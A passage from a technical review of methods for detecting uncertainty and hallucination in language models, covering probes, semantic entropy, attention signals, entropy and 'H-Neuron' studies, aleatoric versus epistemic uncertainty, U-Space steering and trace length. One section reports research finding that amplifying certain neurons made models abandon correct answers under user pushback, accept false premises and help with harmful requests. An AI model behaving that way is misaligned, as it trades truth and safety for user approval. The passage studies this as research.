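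This is smallest when $p = q$, so if a model answers a question correctly 47% of the time, the ideal output is 0.47. The researchers took between 2,048 and 8,192 questions from each dataset and set aside a fifth of them for testing.

The accuracy of the labels limits how good the probe can be. When the researchers checked 100 answers from each of two datasets by hand, they found that the matching rule had graded 98 correctly on TriviaQA but only 86 on WebQuestions. Most of the mistakes came from rejecting correct answers because of their format. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to predict formatting.

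Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to probe. Many try every layer and keep the one that works best, which exaggerates the result if they choose using the test questions. A probe at the end of the question gives correct and incorrect answers the same score, because the hidden state there doesn't depend on what the model writes next. It therefore estimates how hard the question is for the model. A probe at the end of the answer can also use the answer itself, so it can give different scores to two answers to the same question.

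Hidden states can therefore carry information about truthfulness from two sources, the question and the generated answer. Liang and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2026) that applies separate probes to the prompt and the response and combines their outputs.

### Probes that need no answer key

A correctness probe can learn features of a dataset that have little to do with the model's uncertainty. For example, if a model does badly on questions about sport, a probe can score well by recognising the topic, but this will not help on a dataset with no sport questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes*, a 2024 paper from the Oxford group that developed semantic entropy, tried to avoid this problem by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness.

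For each question, the researchers generated one answer by greedy decoding and stored a hidden state. They then sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low at the threshold that minimised the variation within each group, and trained the probe to predict from the stored hidden state which group a question fell into. Training therefore requires sampling many answers per question, but it doesn't require knowing the correct ones. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model.

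On short answers from Llama-2, Mistral and Phi-3 models, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well using the hidden state just before the first token of the answer. Much of the information about how widely the answers would vary was therefore present before the model began to answer, as Nakkiran and colleagues' account of calibration requires.

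Some of the probes' highest scores were on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These questions allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy, which means a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question. To check that the probes were tracking more than this, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B the background passages that come with TriviaQA, which make the answers easy to work out. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although its training had included no such passages. A stricter test would add irrelevant passages of the same length, which should leave the estimate high.

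Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well on the kinds of questions they had seen in training. On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC about 0.08 to 0.11 higher for short answers and 0.02 to 0.06 higher for full-sentence answers. Sampling ten answers and measuring semantic entropy directly worked better than either kind of probe. These results are from 2024, and the models are now old.

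Semantic entropy probes also share the main weakness of semantic entropy, in that they miss errors the model repeats in every sample. A correctness probe trained on such errors could in principle flag them.

Other methods measure the internal states more directly. INSIDE samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states are spread, while U-Space measures late hidden states along four directions associated with uncertainty. But 34 of the 41 hidden-state methods that Liang and colleagues surveyed instead predict a property of the output, usually whether the answer is correct. A high score from one of these means that the hidden state resembles those that came with wrong answers in the method's training data, not necessarily that the model was undecided.

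### Attention as a signal

An attention head gives a weight to each token it can draw on, and the weights sum to 1, so they form a distribution with a measurable spread. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far this distribution is from an even one. For $T$ tokens and attention weights with entropy $H$, the distance is

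$$D = \ln T - H$$

If a head divides its weight equally among four tokens, $D$ is 0. If it gives one token 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, $H$ is 0.17 nats and $D$ is 1.22. Averaging $D$ over the answer gives one number per head, and a linear probe learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.95 on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, across trivia, common misconceptions, multi-step questions and school maths. Simple properties such as answer length predicted correctness little better than chance, so they don't explain the result. But each probe was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, which makes the task easier. On TriviaQA, an ordinary hidden-state probe from earlier research scored slightly higher than this one on the same Llama model (0.850 compared with 0.835).

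The theory behind the signal is less clear than the scores. In van Dijk's account, attention is spread evenly when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, while hallucinations occur when attention concentrates on misleading tokens. Either pattern could produce a high AUROC, because the probe learns separately for each head whether concentrated attention predicts a right or a wrong answer. The results therefore show that attention patterns differ between right and wrong answers, but not that wrong answers come from scattered attention.

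The signal also doesn't seem to depend on a few special heads. Van Dijk's probe had an AUROC of 0.858 in one TriviaQA experiment, and 0.872 after the numbers for the 50 heads it had relied on most were deleted from its input. Those heads still worked as usual inside the model, so the experiment shows that many heads carry similar information, but not what any of them does.

Attention is a more natural signal for judging whether an answer comes from a document in the prompt. The Lookback Ratio method, for example, compares the attention that each head gives to the document with the attention it gives to the text the model has already written. Liang and colleagues point out that most tests of such methods use labels that record whether the document supports the answer, but a model can give a supported answer from memory without using the document.

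### Which parts of the network produce uncertainty?

Teplica and colleagues trained their probes to test whether the parts of a model that produce its answers also produce the information about its uncertainty, or whether separate parts assess each answer after it is produced.

Their first method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary question, such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" In the second, the researchers replace the vectors for the name with zeros, so the model has to answer without the information that identifies him. The third repeats the second, but the researchers copy in the internal state at one location from the first run. If this brings back the right answer, the copied state carried information that the answer depends on.

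The researchers then compared the effect on the answer with the effect on the probe. Let $m$ be the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer and $p$ the probe's output. If the same locations matter equally for both, then

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

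Suppose removing the name lowers $m$ from 0.9 to 0.1 and $p$ from 0.6 to 0.2. A restoration that brings $m$ halfway back, to 0.5, should also bring $p$ halfway back, to 0.4. On 100 factual questions, this rule usually accounted for more than 60% of the variation in $m$ across locations. The important locations were mostly in early layers at the tokens of the name and in later layers at the final token of the prompt. Restoring information about the subject also restored the probe's confidence, which is direct evidence for the route from the question.

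In a second experiment, the researchers switched off one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. The change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but typically accounted for only about a third of the variation. This method is also cruder, because switching off an early or late layer can leave a model unable to write coherent text, which lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to the question.

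Teplica and colleagues conclude that answering and uncertainty depend mostly, but not entirely, on the same parts of the network. Information about the answer and about uncertainty often reached the final token through attention heads in different layers. Restoring a token could also move the correct answer's probability and the probe's confidence in opposite directions. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the correct answer, Google, less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

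If this conclusion is right, a model's uncertainty is not an independent check on its answers, and a fault in recalling a fact could distort both. However, the tracing experiment left out questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.05 or less, because there was almost no correct answer to restore. These include the questions on which the model was confidently wrong, so the evidence for shared parts is weakest for the errors that are hardest to detect. In one such case, about the instrument that Terence Blanchard plays, the probe may have been following the process that produced the wrong answer.

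### Neurons that regulate entropy

Some researchers have looked for uncertainty in individual neurons, meaning single entries in the intermediate vector that a feed-forward network computes. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which have large output weights but very little direct effect on the scores of individual tokens.

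In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, a hidden state has 768 dimensions, and around a dozen directions in that space have almost no direct effect on the token scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. They affect the scores through the rescaling that the model applies to the final hidden state. When an entropy neuron makes the hidden state longer, the rescaling shrinks all of it, including the parts that determine the token scores. Like a higher temperature, this makes the model less certain without changing its first choice.

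Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average value, first letting the rescaling adjust and then holding the rescaling constant. Holding it constant removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the quality of the predictions, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They also identified token frequency neurons, which move the distribution towards or away from how often each token appears in text overall. Models' predictions tend to move towards these frequencies when the models are very uncertain.

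In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and the entropy of its predictions dropped sharply on the second pass. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more certain. On ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but made confidently wrong ones less bad.

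These interventions are good evidence that particular neurons influence a model's token entropy. They also show why entropy does not fully explain errors. If a neuron can change the entropy without changing the most probable token, the same answer can come with different entropies. Raising the entropy this way also will not correct a false answer if the model always picks the most probable token.

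### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that predict false answers. For each model, they selected 1,000 TriviaQA questions that it answered correctly in all ten samples and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly in all ten, never declining to answer. They measured each neuron's contribution as a fraction of its layer's output, focusing on the tokens that stated the answer. They then trained a classifier with a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to zero, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

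In each of six models, classifiers used less than 0.1% of the neurons to detect false answers. On new TriviaQA answers, half of them false, they were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, accuracy varied from 43% to 97% depending on the model.

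The researchers then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Increasing the activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, believe misleading text in the prompt, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. Reducing it generally had the opposite effect, although some models' behaviour did not change steadily with the factor. Gao and colleagues interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. Over-compliance could help explain why a model answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but not why it gives one false name rather than another. A neuron that promotes compliance is also not necessarily a measure of uncertainty.

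Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using somewhat different labels. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on BioASQ, but only 0.63 on a set of questions from web searches.

Their interventions had much smaller effects. Switching off the selected neurons reduced Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the medical model's accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues take these changes as confirmation of a causal effect because they were statistically significant. But accuracy fell, and one would hope that switching off the source of hallucinations would raise it. The comparison with random neurons from the same layers also raises doubts, because switching those off lowered Gemma's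 accuracy by 1.4 points, to 48.2%, and raised the medical model's by 1.8 points, to 50.4%. These results weaken the idea that the selected neurons produce false answers to ordinary factual questions. They don't contradict Gao and colleagues' findings about compliance, which Cavus and colleagues did not test.

Neurons outside the selected set also carry the information. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 selected neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a lasso penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. The selection also changed when the researchers resampled the training data, and a different penalty, which shares weight among correlated neurons, ranked mostly different neurons at the top. A short list of neurons can therefore detect errors well even if the errors arise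 elsewhere in the model.

### What a successful probe proves

If a probe predicts errors on new questions, the hidden states contain information about those errors that a simple classifier can extract. Researchers call such information decodable. The probe still needs a control, because earlier research found that probes can reach high accuracy on tasks with random labels, as Cavus and colleagues note. To be convincing, a probe has to do clearly better on the real labels than on random ones.

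A probe can decode information that has no effect on what the model does. Liang and colleagues divided a hidden state into the directions that most affect the token scores and those that affect them only weakly. A probe restricted to the weak directions still predicted correctness with a high AUROC, although it added almost no information beyond what the strong directions provided. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the weak directions. Testing that requires intervening along them, for example by steering.

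## Can a signal show where the doubt comes from?

A language model may give widely varying answers to a question because it never learned the fact, because the question has two readings, because its sources disagree, or because many answers are correct. The answers may also differ only in wording, but grouping them by meaning removes most of that variation. Each cause calls for a different response. If the model doesn't know the fact, it should look it up or say "I don't know". If the question is ambiguous, it should ask what the user means. If many answers are correct, as when the user asks for any desert animal, it should just give one. A score that rises in all these cases doesn't show which response is appropriate.

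### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the question itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data could reduce it. To separate the two mathematically, researchers imagine a collection of models that all fit the training data, each with its own parameters $\theta$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the total uncertainty is then a sum of two terms:

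$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is how much uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we learned which model was correct. This term counts as epistemic uncertainty and is high when the models disagree.

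Suppose there are two equally plausible models and a yes-or-no question. If both models give each answer a probability of 0.5, the average is also 50/50 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the first term is 1 and the second is 0. All the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with a coin toss. If instead one model is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no", the average and the total entropy stay the same, but each model's own entropy is 0. The first term is then 0 and the second is 1, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. Anyone who sees only the averaged prediction can't tell these cases apart.

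Researchers don't even agree on how much epistemic uncertainty the second case has. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that it has the highest possible amount if the term means disagreement between plausible models. Some researchers instead define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, which puts it close to its minimum because the data have ruled out all but two. Others define it by how far a question lies from the training data, and the example doesn't include enough information to determine that.

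### Why the split is hard to apply to language models

The formula requires a distribution over parameters, and there is no practical way to get one for large language models. Liang and colleagues note that there are too many parameters to approximate such a distribution, and that they are often inaccessible. Sampling ten answers from one model doesn't help, because the parameters stay the same. The spread of those answers estimates the entropy of a single model, which is aleatoric under the formula. But a model that has never learned a date will also spread its answers over many dates, so this supposedly aleatoric quantity includes a good deal of uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

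Researchers have tried various substitutes for the missing distribution. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses a small group of different language models of similar size, and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much less the models agree with each other than each agrees with itself across repeated samples. This can catch a model that gives the same false answer in every sample, if the other models don't share the mistake. Clarification ensembling uses a single model and compares its answers to several more specific versions of the question. Disagreement between the answers to different versions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty that remains within each version counts as epistemic.

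Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the context. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. No amount of knowledge would settle the answer from those words alone, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2009 argument by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the labels only reflect which uncertainties the person building the model intends to reduce.

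Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the split is a poor fit for chatbots, and propose studying how models detect missing information, ask about it and describe the doubt that remains. They quote Baan and colleagues (2023), who wrote that the boundary "is not always clear cut" and wanted a more general framework for language. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats an incomplete request and a gap in the model's knowledge as separate problems.

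There is also evidence that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty often measure nearly the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), which found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods, including one applied to an image classifier. *From Answers to Interpretations* found substantial correlations in language models too, with both estimates computed from the answers to clarified questions.

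Many researchers still separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* offers an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty that correlates less with the epistemic one. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) uses aleatoric uncertainty to detect vague medical questions, which could lead a chatbot to give advice for the wrong situation. Even Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms are useful during training, such as when choosing new examples to learn from, as long as researchers define them. To explain a particular wrong answer, it seems more useful to investigate which kind of uncertainty was involved than to compute a number for each.

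### Tests on questions with several answers

Researchers usually test uncertainty signals on questions that are supposed to have one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why the signals work there and fail elsewhere. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, which covers all the correct answers:

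$$\text{total} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the model's distribution moves away from it. If a question has only one right answer, this term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. A wide spread then guarantees a large epistemic error, because no answer, including the right one, can have a high probability. The error is usually small when the spread is narrow, since a well-trained model is rarely confident and wrong.

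This reasoning fails when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The epistemic term is 1 bit if only one is right and 0 if both are equally good. The model's output is the same in both cases, so nothing computed from that output can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*, and one model is certain of "Elsa" while another is certain of "Anna". As in the earlier example, the disagreement comes to 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, even though both answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution from how often Wikipedia supports each answer, which gives 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. The models' 50/50 average is only about 0.09 bits from that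 estimate.

They tested the signals on six models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using two sets of questions with several right answers, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They measured how often a signal ranked two questions in the right order by epistemic error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is guessing:

| Signal | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
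| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

These results depend on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but its epistemic error is infinite because it gives "Anna" a probability of zero. The low scores therefore show that the signals don't track this kind of mismatch, but not that they fail to flag wrong answers. The contrast with TriviaQA is also imperfect. Tomov and colleagues treat TriviaQA as free of ambiguity, but *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous.

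Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, ran a test that doesn't need a true distribution. They built 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is the first question without a detail needed to answer it. People checked the questions and corrected them where necessary.

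They then applied 16 methods to five models and measured how much the average quality of the answers improved when they discarded the most doubtful ones. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is ideal. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 on a mix of questions with one answer and questions with a missing detail. The confidence that models stated in words scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42 on the same three sets. All 16 methods did worse on the second and third sets than on the first.

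The methods gave uncertainty scores that were too high when a question had several right answers, even if the model answered correctly. The scores were too low when a question lacked details, because the models usually settled on one reading and answered it consistently. Scores on these incomplete questions were lower than on ordinary questions the models got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues counted any answer to an incomplete question as an error unless the model asked for clarification, which the models almost never did. This counted reasonable guesses at the user's meaning as failures, but the low scores still show that the signals did not reflect the ambiguity.

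*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why an ambiguous question may produce no visible doubt. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to give, so its answers will agree with each other because of a gap in its knowledge. Ignorance therefore does not always make a model's answers vary more.

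CircleClar estimates which correct answers a particular model has learned. The model first lists all plausible answers. For each one, it writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, then answers that question several times. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably repeats it. It identified the learned answers more accurately than the alternative methods in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Because it tests how the answers change when the question changes, it can provide better evidence of ambiguity than a single score. However, a model could also consistently repeat a false answer, for example by inventing a third film and an actor to go with it.

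*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) tries to identify which words in a question cause the doubt. It could check this only indirectly, because its test questions are labelled for whether they are ambiguous but not for which words make them so. The paper tests whether its combined score picks out ambiguous questions, and a good result doesn't show that the method picked out the right words.

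### U-Space: reading four kinds of doubt

Tomov and colleagues' proof covers signals computed from the distribution over answers. Hidden states contain more information, so they might still show the source of a model's doubt. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify that source from hidden states. It divides doubt into ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information or knowledge), conflicting evidence, and general uncertainty (doubt with no particular cause). Its method finds a direction in the hidden states for each category, without training on right and wrong answers.

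Braun and colleagues take anchor words from two published lists, one of 61 words that express doubt and one of 348 that express certainty. A separate language model assigns each word to the category whose one-line definition it matches best. Typical doubt words are "unclear" for ambiguity, "unknown" for incompleteness, "contradictory" for conflicting evidence and "dubious" for general uncertainty. The team keeps only words that form a single token, which for Gemma 4 leaves 12 to 15 doubt words and 74 to 95 certainty words in each category.

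The next step is to find which change in a middle layer's hidden state would make the model more likely to produce a given word. The answer is easy to calculate at the last layer, where the model converts hidden states directly into token scores. To carry it back to an earlier layer, the researchers use a Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in the final hidden state changes when a number in the earlier one changes slightly. The exact values depend on the prompt, so they average over many ordinary passages of text and over the current and later tokens. They take this technique, the J-lens, from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026). The direction for word $a$ is

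$$g_a = \bar{J}^{\top}\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, W_U^{\top}\, e_a$$

From right to left, $e_a$ selects the word, and $W_U^{\top}$ gives the direction that raises its score at the last layer. Then $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ accounts for a fixed scaling of each number, and $\bar{J}^{\top}$ carries the direction back through the averaged Jacobian.

For each category, they average the directions of the doubt words and the directions of the certainty words separately, giving every word equal weight. Subtracting the second average from the first removes what the two have in common and leaves a direction that points from certainty to doubt. The four directions still overlap, so the researchers adjust them to be at right angles to each other. With the four original directions as the columns of $B$, the adjusted set is

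$$U = B\,(B^{\top}B)^{-1/2}$$

This spreads the adjustment over all the directions instead of keeping one fixed and moving the others. Two directions 53 degrees apart, for example, would each turn outwards by about 18 degrees. The four adjusted directions define the U-Space.

To read a token, the method measures how far its hidden state points along each of the four directions, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It rescales the four measurements to a standard overall length, doubles them, and applies a smooth function that makes them all positive:

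$$s_c = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{2\hat{\alpha}_c}\big)$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}_c$ is the rescaled measurement for category $c$. Dividing each $s_c$ by the sum of all four gives the token's mix of doubts, and repeating this for every token shows how the mix changes as the model writes. Braun and colleagues combine the length of $s$ at the end of the reasoning trace with the average token entropy to get a single overall score. In their tests, this score predicted errors somewhat better than existing methods.

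The mix can be misleading on its own. A token that points equally towards doubt in all four categories gets a share of 25% for each, but so does a token that points equally towards certainty in all four. They differ only in the length of $s$, which is about 2.6 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Even the length doesn't measure how strongly the hidden state points into the U-Space, because the rescaling has already removed that information, so a token with almost no connection to doubt can produce the same reading as one with a strong connection. A token that points only towards ambiguity gets a share of just 51% for ambiguity, with the rest split among the other three.

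### Steering along the four directions

Braun and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. In Qwen3.5, they added a multiple of one direction $u_c$ to the hidden states in 23 of the model's 64 layers:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\,\|h\|\,u_c$$

The strength $\lambda$ is relative to the size of the hidden state, so a value of 0.08 adds a vector 8% as long as the state. In one set of examples, they added the vector while the model read the question. In another, they applied the ambiguity direction to 50 tokens in the middle of a reasoning trace, leaving everything before that point unchanged. They report that steering could make the model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions.

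This is evidence that the directions can influence how much doubt the model expresses. However, the researchers built the directions from whatever makes words such as "unclear" and "doubtful" more likely, so adding them should make the model sound doubtful. This doesn't show that the same directions cause doubt when a model isn't being steered. The paper also illustrates the effect with individual examples instead of measuring how often it occurs. A stronger test would steer the model on hundreds of questions, compare the results with those from random directions of the same size, and check that each direction produces its own kind of doubt.

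### Does U-Space show why doubt arises?

Braun and colleagues chose the four categories themselves, drawing on earlier classifications of imperfect information, and say the list is not meant to be complete. It has no category for questions with several right answers, although Goloburda and colleagues found that such questions raise uncertainty scores even when there is no error. The "incompleteness" category also combines two causes that call for different responses, a detail the user left out and a fact the model never learned. Because every token gets a share for each category, readers can't tell from the readings when the real cause is missing from the list.

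The best evidence that the categories correspond to something in the model comes from a test of Qwen3.5 with 12 pairs of prompts per category. The prompts in each pair are almost identical, but only one contains the problem. One ambiguity pair describes a morning van and an evening van, then says either "It was loaded to three quarters of capacity" or "The morning van was loaded to three quarters of capacity". For each category, Braun and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden states between the paired prompts and used the J-lens to find the words that this average difference made more likely.

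The ambiguity difference ranked "ambiguous" second among 248,320 tokens, and the one for conflicting evidence ranked "controversial" second. The incompleteness difference favoured words for being unable to do something, in several languages. None of the prompts contained such vocabulary, and random directions produced no meaningful words. This shows that the model's hidden states respond somewhat differently to different known problems. But the differences for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities between 0.51 and 0.65, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences are also averages over 12 pairs, so they don't show how often a reading would identify the problem in a single new question.

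The paper illustrates the token readings with only a few answers. In one example, a train ticket is half price for passengers under 16 and Sam's ticket cost £14. Qwen3.5 assumes that Sam is under 16, which the question doesn't state, and calculates a full fare of £28. The chart marks the 10% of tokens with the highest readings for incompleteness, so it would mark some tokens even in an answer with no missing information. Another example asks whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The reading of incompleteness at "specifies" makes sense, because the answer is explaining there that Shakespeare doesn't give Hamlet's handedness. The readings of ambiguity at "play" and general uncertainty at the final "her" are much harder to interpret.

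Braun and colleagues did run a suitable test for emotions, using directions built in the same way. Among 1,262 online comments that people had labelled negative, the fear direction picked out the fearful comments with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a general negative-feeling direction. The anger and sadness directions also did better than the general one. The method can therefore distinguish related categories in at least one setting.

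They report no equivalent test for the four kinds of doubt, so the claim that U-Space shows why uncertainty arises remains unproven. Goloburda and colleagues' questions would make a good first test. If the ambiguity reading works, it should be higher for questions with a missing detail than for the complete versions, and separate the two better than the general uncertainty reading does. It should also stay low when the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer. Conflicting evidence would be harder to test. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* uses a dataset of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, but describes it as very small.

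## How well do the signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

U-Space may not show why a model is in doubt, but its overall score can still help predict wrong answers. Braun and colleagues compared it with twelve other scores on three recent open models that write a reasoning trace before answering: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which cover mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro), olympiad maths (Omni-MATH), graduate-level subjects (SuperGPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). Gemma and Qwen were right about four times in five, and Magistral about two times in three. These are the average AUROCs for seven of the scores, first for all answers and then for answers of similar length:

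| Score | All answers | Similar length |
|---|---|---|
| U-Space combined with token entropy | 0.711 | 0.692 |
| TokUR (reruns the model with slightly altered parameters) | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Feature-Gaps (hidden-state method fitted to labelled data) | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |

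The differences among the best signals are small. Nine of the twelve alternatives came within 0.05 of the best score, and on Magistral the U-Space score did worse than a simple token count (0.657 compared with 0.678). Semantic entropy barely beat average token entropy, although it requires ten extra answers and average token entropy requires none. Semantic entropy's grouping of answers by meaning helped much more in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 experiment, where the models wrote no long reasoning traces.

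Averaging over a whole trace may also lose useful information. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* describes how uncertainty changes over a trace, such as whether it rises or falls and how steadily. Across five models, these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807. This is the best result and comes from school maths and logic problems, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.711 above.

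### Comparing answers of similar length

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so any score that rises with length will predict errors to some extent, whether or not it measures doubt. To control for this, Braun and colleagues sorted each model's answers to each benchmark by token count and split them into ten roughly equal groups. They computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results, weighting by group size.

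Answers in the same group have nearly the same length, so token count can barely rank them. Its AUROC falls from 0.686 to 0.524, and the remaining 0.024 above chance probably comes from small length differences within the groups. Grouping by length causes this fall, so it doesn't mean that length was uninformative. TokUR's AUROC fell by 0.094, so much of its apparent success came from tracking length. Semantic entropy and average token entropy lost less than 0.02 each.

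Comparing only answers of equal length can also discard real information about uncertainty, because a hard problem may make a model both less certain and more likely to give longer answers. The length-adjusted figures show what an uncertainty score adds beyond a token count, but the unadjusted figures are a better guide to how well the score would flag errors in practice.

### When length is useful information

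Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, compared six reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they came from on ten datasets. In the reasoning models, trace length predicted errors about as well as the models' stated confidence did, with average AUROCs differing by no more than 0.02 or 0.03. In the original Qwen2.5 models, trace length was a poor signal, with an average AUROC of 0.56 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

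Length and stated confidence also carry partly different information. When Devic and colleagues put the two on a common scale and added them, the sum separated right answers from wrong ones better than either one alone in 110 of 120 tests on the larger models.

One reason longer traces might go with errors is that hard problems need more steps. On 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty, trace length still predicted errors among problems with the same rating. But a problem that GPT-4o rates as easy may be hard for the model being tested, so length could still reflect difficulty for that model.

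The other possible reason is the length bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less. Devic and colleagues trained a model with a version that removes this division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.591, compared with 0.585 under standard GRPO. The length bias therefore isn't needed for the effect, which was weak in both cases.

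*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) disputes that reasoning training is what makes length informative. The study includes two Qwen3 models that can reason or answer directly using the same parameters, plus four models from other families. On 500 maths problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

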